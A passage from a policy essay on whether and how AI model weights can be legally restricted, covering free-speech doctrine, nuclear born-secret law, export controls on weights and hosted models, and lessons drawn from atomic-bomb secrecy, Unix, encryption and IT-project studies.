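Mark and Scher disagree with Paradis because they take the weights to be instructions to a machine, while Paradis takes them to be the data on which the instructions operate. Both descriptions are technically defensible. The weights look like data because a separate program multiplies the inputs by them, but they also look like instructions because changing only the weights can turn a translator into a tool for writing exploits. The distinction between data and instructions is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much protection weights deserve. The purpose of the restriction is a better basis, and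 the courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both considered what the code could do.

If Paradis is right, a government would face less legal risk regulating dangerous uses and the programs that run models. If Mark and Scher are right, it can restrict the weights more easily than the recipe for making them. That would help against leaks of models, but not against rivals learning algorithmic insights.

### Licences before release

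A court would also look at how the government restricts weights. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish between classifying AI research as secret and requiring approval before a model is released. Courts would presume that classification was unconstitutional unless officials could show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. An approval requirement would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept more readily if the procedure protects the applicant.

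The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a state could require a licence to show a film only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and carry the burden of proof. An AI regulator would struggle to decide quickly, since testing a model properly takes time. The order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was issued without a hearing, in a private letter that gave few reasons, so it would be a bad template for licensing speech.

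In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because protections such as prompt decisions and a right of appeal would help developers whether or not the Constitution requires them, and would make the system more likely to survive if a court later sided with Paradis. But they would also slow down officials who thought a model was dangerous, and an appeal can't undo a wrongly approved release of weights.

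Regulating weights faces obstacles besides free speech. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies decide questions of great economic importance without clear authority. They worry that even then an agency's normal rule-making would be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

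### Secret from birth

Nuclear secrecy is the main exception to the American habit of publishing first. Officials normally have to decide to classify information, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons, called restricted data, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. This "born secret" rule is why Keith Brueckner's privately developed ideas about fusion could be classified before he had filed his patents.

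Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, ask what the rule would mean for AI. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The government can also ask a judge to stop anyone who is about to break the law, as it did with Howard Morland's article. Morland had used public sources, but the government argued that the danger lay in connecting concepts that nobody had published together. A language model routinely makes new connections between published facts, so an answer that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could be restricted data even if every fact in it came from a public source.

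Zhang and Henderson distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. If a provider can filter a hosted model's answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers are restricted data. But if anyone can extract the information from published weights, the weights themselves may have been born secret, and the developer would have created that secret during training without noticing. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the rule might cover just the weights responsible for the nuclear information, but developers can't reliably identify those in a finished model. In practice, the government would probably have to treat the whole file as secret, including capabilities unrelated to nuclear weapons.

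A developer would also have trouble finding out whether it held such a file. Someone has to recognise restricted data in the model's answers, and the people best able to do so have security clearances and can't discuss what they know. Zhang and Henderson note that a few large companies can consult the government privately, and call for a clear process that smaller developers can also use.

The rule about intent could also reward companies that avoid testing their models for nuclear risks, unless the government offers some protection to those that test. In Morland's case, the judge inferred largely from the danger of the article that its publisher had reason to expect harm. A company that tests its models and publishes warnings supplies the same sort of evidence against itself.

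Prosecutors rarely use these powers. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained restricted data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act. A trial over secret information can also reveal more of it, so officials often deal with leaks privately.

Even if the Act applies to weights, it covers only nuclear information, where a model adds least. The United States has no equivalent rule for information about hacking or making viruses. The Act could still interfere with other laws. Zhang and Henderson point out that it may already override state rules on nuclear information. That would have affected part of the AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed.

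Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. The Act fits research better than weights because an algorithmic insight is an idea, like the principle of the hydrogen bomb. But such research is also what the First Amendment protects most clearly.

### The exclusion for published material

American export controls apply to information as well as goods, but largely exempt information that is already public. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, but exclude "published" material, meaning material the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. The State Department's rules for weapons have a narrower exclusion for material in the "public domain", with a list of acceptable channels such as bookshops and libraries.

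Under the Commerce Department's exclusion, a developer may need a licence to send a weights file to one company abroad, but not to post the same file for everyone in the world. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online, though published weights are the finished product rather than a blueprint.

The exclusion for published information has two justifications. The first is that controlling something everyone already has is futile. This holds for weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but it doesn't justify exempting the original decision to publish them. The second is that scientists should be free to discuss their work. This applies fully to a paper about a model, but much less to a file containing the model's weights.

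The government has already made exceptions for files that machines can use to make things. The State Department treated Defense Distributed's gun-printing files as a possible illegal export even though the group had made them public. Under rules that took effect in 2020, the Commerce Department can require a licence to post a file online if a machine can use it directly to make certain gun parts. Officials could write a similar exception for weights with dangerous abilities. It would invite a First Amendment challenge, and it would apply only to developers within reach of American law, so Moonshot could keep publishing weights from China.

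### The control on unpublished weights

The Biden administration first controlled weights in January 2025, but it exempted open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model's architecture is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas training new weights is much harder. The Bureau worried that storing advanced weights abroad, even with an ally, would make theft or diversion to a hostile country more likely.

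The AI diffusion rule created a new export classification, 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the classification covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exporting them to any destination required a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. The rule also applied to some weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

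Weights fit awkwardly into the Bureau's classification system, where D stands for software and E for technology, which broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The rule describes AI models as software programs but classifies their weights under E. People who receive technology in this sense normally learn how to make or operate a product, while those who receive weights get the product itself and learn little about how to make another.

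Nobody found out how well the control would work, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and companies did not have to comply with most of it until the 15th of that month. The control would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open-weight model or sending questions to a hosted one.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June 2026 directive went further than the 2025 rule because it restricted use, which did not require the weights to leave Anthropic's servers. ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5* finds the exact legal framework unclear, apart from the doctrine of deemed exports. Under that doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to the foreigner's country.

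The doctrine fits a visiting engineer who studies secret drawings, because the engineer takes the knowledge home. A customer of a hosted model receives answers but gains no access to the weights. If every use of a program on an American server counted as an export of that program, ordinary online software companies would be exporting whenever a foreign customer logged in.

There is a reasonable argument that export controls should also cover remote use of a model. The controls exist to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and a foreign intelligence service that can use a model for hacking has the capability whether or not it has the weights. Earlier controls could usually treat possession and use as the same thing, because an army had to have a missile guidance system to use it. Hosting lets people use a model without possessing it. Congress could regulate remote access explicitly,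 which would be clearer than stretching the word "export" to cover it. China's draft rules address remote access explicitly.

### When the answer is the export

A model's answers can raise the same problem even if using the model is not an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some answers. The rules define controlled technical information by what it is useful for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model produced it. A workable design for a missile guidance system would therefore need a licence if it appeared in a chat with someone abroad.

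The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce information controlled under the State Department's weapons rules. It asked direct questions, without jailbreaks, and an expert on those rules judged the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The test shows that the problem exists but not how serious it is, because nobody checked the answers by building anything from them.

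The exclusion for published material may not help the developer. A model can combine public facts into something that no source contains, and giving that answer to one person is not publication. Some of the training text may also have reached the internet in a way that does not count as publication under the State Department's rules.

When a model gives a foreign user an answer that is illegal to export, the user is the recipient, so *Just Security* concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. To comply, the company would have to know what each answer contained and who was reading it. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian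 in Russia. Experts can take hours to classify a single document, but a model answers in seconds, and the user may be lying about their nationality.

A model that refused every question that touches on a controlled subject would avoid the problem, but it would be of little use to engineers because the rules cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing. *Just Security* recommends focusing on the most sensitive subjects and taking account of what foreign models can already do. For companies whose foreign staff may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, it suggests the access plans and logs that universities and defence contractors already use.

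Much of this scheme does not apply to open-weight models. If someone in Moscow downloads a published model and runs it on a computer in Moscow, the answer never crosses a border. The law could therefore hold a company responsible for an answer from its hosted model but impose no comparable duty for the same answer from weights it had published. A developer worried about liability would then have a reason to publish its weights, even though published weights are harder to control.

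### Questions no court has answered

No American court has decided whether weights are speech, whether they can be born secret, or whether using a hosted model is an export. The older cases also left legal questions open, partly because the government ended several disputes before a higher court could rule. It settled with Bernstein. It also dropped its case against *The Progressive*, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. More recently, it withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days, during which Anthropic complied.

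Informal controls give judges even less to examine. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's review of new models as a licensing system in practice. By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework for that review. Developers can't easily challenge rules they haven't seen, and those that depend on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge them.

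The Eighth Circuit is considering a case about a Minnesota law against tools that produce fake nude images of real people. The law holds companies liable whatever they knew or intended. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the case may settle what state of mind the law must require before an AI company is liable. The case is not about weights, but a ruling could influence how courts treat a developer that published a model without knowing what others would be able to do with it.

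## Can a precedent still teach something when the objects differ?

A judge deciding whether weights are speech must start from older cases about films and encryption programs. Researchers who advise governments on AI don't have to start from history, but many do, often from nuclear weapons. A bomb and a weights file differ in many ways, and how much that matters depends on what people use the comparison for.

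### What 43 works took from nuclear history

Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that link AI with terms such as "arms control". She kept those that mainly concern AI's risks or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, then followed up their reference lists. She left out works that discuss the analogy without properly examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that make no recommendations for AI. That left 43, in four problem areas:

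- Early development. Several works study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control of the bomb.
- International security. Researchers adapt ideas such as deterrence to rivalry over AI. One scheme, "Chips for Peace", would share AI's benefits widely but restrict chips for countries that stay outside it.
- International institutions. A frequent model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
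- Domestic safety rules. These works look at nuclear power stations, for example at who pays for an accident and how operators report near misses.

The selection rules bias the sample towards work that finds the nuclear comparison useful. Someone who thinks the comparison worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear treaty in order to advise on AI, and the search did not target newspapers and magazines, where some of the strongest criticism appeared. The sample therefore shows how researchers use nuclear history, but not how often it guides them well.

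Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private groups do much of the work, and that AI develops fast and unpredictably. They also note that Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb does, while people still disagree about the risks of AI. Nearly all these objections concern AI in general. The main one specific to weights is Sastry and colleagues' point that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to publishing weights.

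### What the differences damage

Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even without close similarity. It supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and widens the range of policies people will consider.

A concept can be useful even where the original theory doesn't hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* borrows from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it. In the AI version, states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter each other from seeking dominance. Comparing the two helps show what such a threat depends on and where it is weak. A saboteur can cripple a data centre during training but can't destroy hidden copies of the finished weights. The concept of deterrence still applies, but nobody can assume it would work as it did in the Cold War.

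The differences do not weaken the third use. Between 1944 and 1951, prominent scientists and officials seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. That makes an equally drastic plan for AI harder to dismiss as absurd. Their discussions are not evidence that such a plan would work, and governments never adopted the nuclear one.

Some warnings also carry over to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such a body, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would have the same reason to reject a treaty that preserved an American lead in AI, and it would hardly matter that the treaty controlled weights rather than plutonium.

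Other warnings are predictions. "Secrecy failed at Los Alamos, so it will fail for weights" has the same form as "controls on uranium worked, so controls on weights will work", and either inference can fail if weights differ from the earlier case in a relevant way. Hatz counts lessons about failed secrecy among the uses of precedent that don't need close similarity, but predictions like the first one seem to need it.

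Copying a policy outright requires the most similarity between the things being regulated. Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, because inspectors can measure uranium but struggle to monitor software that spreads easily and changes quickly. This difference is itself instructive, and several works respond to it by proposing to inspect chips instead, where the comparison with uranium enrichment holds better.

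A comparison can mislead even people who use it only to find ideas, because it directs their attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They looked for the matching patterns of frequencies for years, until quantum theory explained the light differently. The nuclear comparison may similarly keep attention on governments and treaties, and away from the opportunist who downloads a file.

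### Soviet spies and AI ideas

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) gives a careful version of the warning about secrecy. He treats the bomb's history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can offer hints but not a map.

In September 1941 a British official sent the Soviet Union a summary of Britain's main report on the atomic bomb, about two months after the report was finished. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from spies that reactors could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages in total. By common estimates, this material saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

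Ord infers that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, so rivals would stay close behind. A developer that planned to build very powerful AI first, and to work out how to control it just before finishing, would have almost no time to work that out. Ord concludes that safety research must go on alongside capability research.

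Ord's own dates suggest a wider range. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that a reactor should produce plutonium suitable for a bomb, and the Soviet Union learned this 34 months later. Rivals also missed published ideas. Soviet physicists published a paper in 1940 showing that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists, who had measured it wrongly, never corrected the mistake and had to depend on scarce heavy water.

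Ord's main worry about the argument is that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and they had unusual advantages. They were wartime allies of the countries they spied on, and many of their agents were communists who did not want money. Ord replies that a belief in open technology might motivate people to leak today. People may also leak through carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that staff can give away insights in conference talks.

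The argument relies on ideas being small enough for one willing person to pass on. Algorithmic insights share this property, but weights don't. If a typed page holds about 3,000 characters, at one byte each, the spies' haul comes to

10,000 × 3,000 bytes = 30 megabytes

The example model's 1-terabyte file is about 33,000 times as large as the Soviet haul. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, the weights would take three months to transfer, while the Soviet haul would take four minutes. Limits that could stop a theft of weights would therefore do little to stop a theft of ideas, and we can't use Ord's leak rate to predict how often weights will leak.

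Stealing weights also has different consequences. Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight" (sudden progress by talented people) and "grind" (steady progress that takes money and labour). Scientific work made up only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Soviet spies could steal only the insight, whereas a weights file contains the results of both.

Ord's advice about safety research still holds, because rivals can catch up without stealing a file. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. A lead that short leaves little time for last-minute work on safety.

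### Unix, encryption and copied music

*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* is Alec Muffett's reply to RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights. Muffett, who has worked with large computers since 1985, thinks RAND's advice would suit a company's staff database but is useless for the weights of leading models. He says he has watched similar efforts fail with the Unix operating system, encryption, music and films.

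The telephone company AT&T owned Unix. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T let them have it under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored the conditions and passed copies around. By about 1995 Linux, a free system with open source code, had become a credible replacement, and Unix turned into a commodity. Muffett's argument thus relies on people leaking the copies they need and on a free substitute making the secret worthless.

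| Precedent | Why the restriction failed | Does this apply to a hosted model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Unix source code | Researchers needed copies and shared them | Only if the developer gives outsiders the file |
| Encryption | Programmers could write their own version of a published method | No, because training also takes thousands of chips |
| Music and films | Every customer had a copy that worked | No, because customers get answers, not the file |
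| Linux as a substitute for Unix | Volunteers could write it on ordinary computers | Partly, because companies with enough chips publish substitutes |

Meta's first LLaMA model, which Muffett cites, fits the Unix case closely, because Meta gave the file to researchers and it soon leaked. But Meta later committed to limiting access to its most advanced unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Unix spread through its many authorised readers, and a file that few employees can reach doesn't have them. Muffett also points to hobbyists who run a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. The developer chose to publish that model, so the example is evidence about substitutes for protected models, not about failed protection.

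Muffett has been largely right about substitutes, which appear within months. China, one of three countries he expected to benefit from openness, now dominates open-weight models. His prediction that openness will win commercially has not come true so far. In July 2026, Axios described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as still depending on closed models.

Protection can still be useful. By Muffett's own dates, AT&T's restrictions lasted about twenty years before a good substitute existed, and enthusiasts kept many of the leaked copies to themselves. AT&T was protecting a business that a free substitute could ruin, while a developer that withholds a model able to write exploits may only want to give others a few months to repair their software. But the comparison with copied music fits well once a developer publishes weights, because anyone with a copy can make another.

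The letter that Microsoft and other companies published in July 2026 draws a different lesson from software history: transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Open source can make software safer because outsiders read the code, find flaws and get them repaired. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

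Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace this thinking to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Users still keep their key secret, and Hall and colleagues stress that the principle doesn't require disclosing every detail. They also note that researchers often have to judge AI models by inputs and outputs alone. Published weights let outsiders learn more, but nobody can read weights for flaws the way they can read source code, or repair every copy. The precedent therefore supports publishing designs and known faults more strongly than it supports publishing weights.

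### The uniqueness trap

People can use the differences between weights and earlier restricted technologies as an excuse to ignore lessons they dislike. Officials who want controls can dismiss the failures of encryption controls in the 1990s by saying that weights are unlike encryption, and companies that want to publish weights can dismiss the successes of nuclear inspections by saying that weights are unlike uranium. This is easier to do when the technology is new. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) observes that unfamiliar technologies and designs lead managers to overestimate how much their projects differ from others.

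Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Fifty-nine answered 7 or higher. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found that, in all 59 cases, someone in the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager gave a 10 to a warehouse software installation because it was new to the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the software in nearly 1,000 other places. Cost overruns were about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the scale.

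That link is only a correlation, and a manager whose project is in trouble may be more likely to call it unique. IT projects also resemble one another far more than bombs resemble AI models. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust the feeling that something is new. Meta might have expected the LLaMA leak if it had considered what happened when AT&T sent Unix to universities.

Treating two different things as alike is at least as risky as exaggerating their differences. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise breaking an unfamiliar project into parts and finding precedents for each. For weights, that means comparing how copies spread with films, how they are produced with enriched uranium, and how they are used with software exploits.

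The test of relevance set out at the start applies equally to people who like a precedent and people who reject it, so it also makes it harder for either group to make excuses. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) stresses how distinctive AI is, but accepts that listing differences doesn't produce a workable model for governing it.

A loose precedent can also provide a minimum estimate. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost risks of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations, with no earlier programme to go by. The official proposed using the record of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, on the assumption that nuclear work would be riskier, and adjusting the estimate later. Ord similarly argues that secrets that leaked in wartime might be even harder for a company to keep in peacetime.

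A precedent can establish a minimum risk of leaks only if we know whether the differences raise or lower that risk. Few companies are as strict as Los Alamos was, so their algorithmic insights are probably at least as likely to leak as its secrets were. For model weights, the differences conflict. A company may have weaker security than Los Alamos, but the file is far harder to carry away, so the wartime leaks don't establish a minimum risk for weights.
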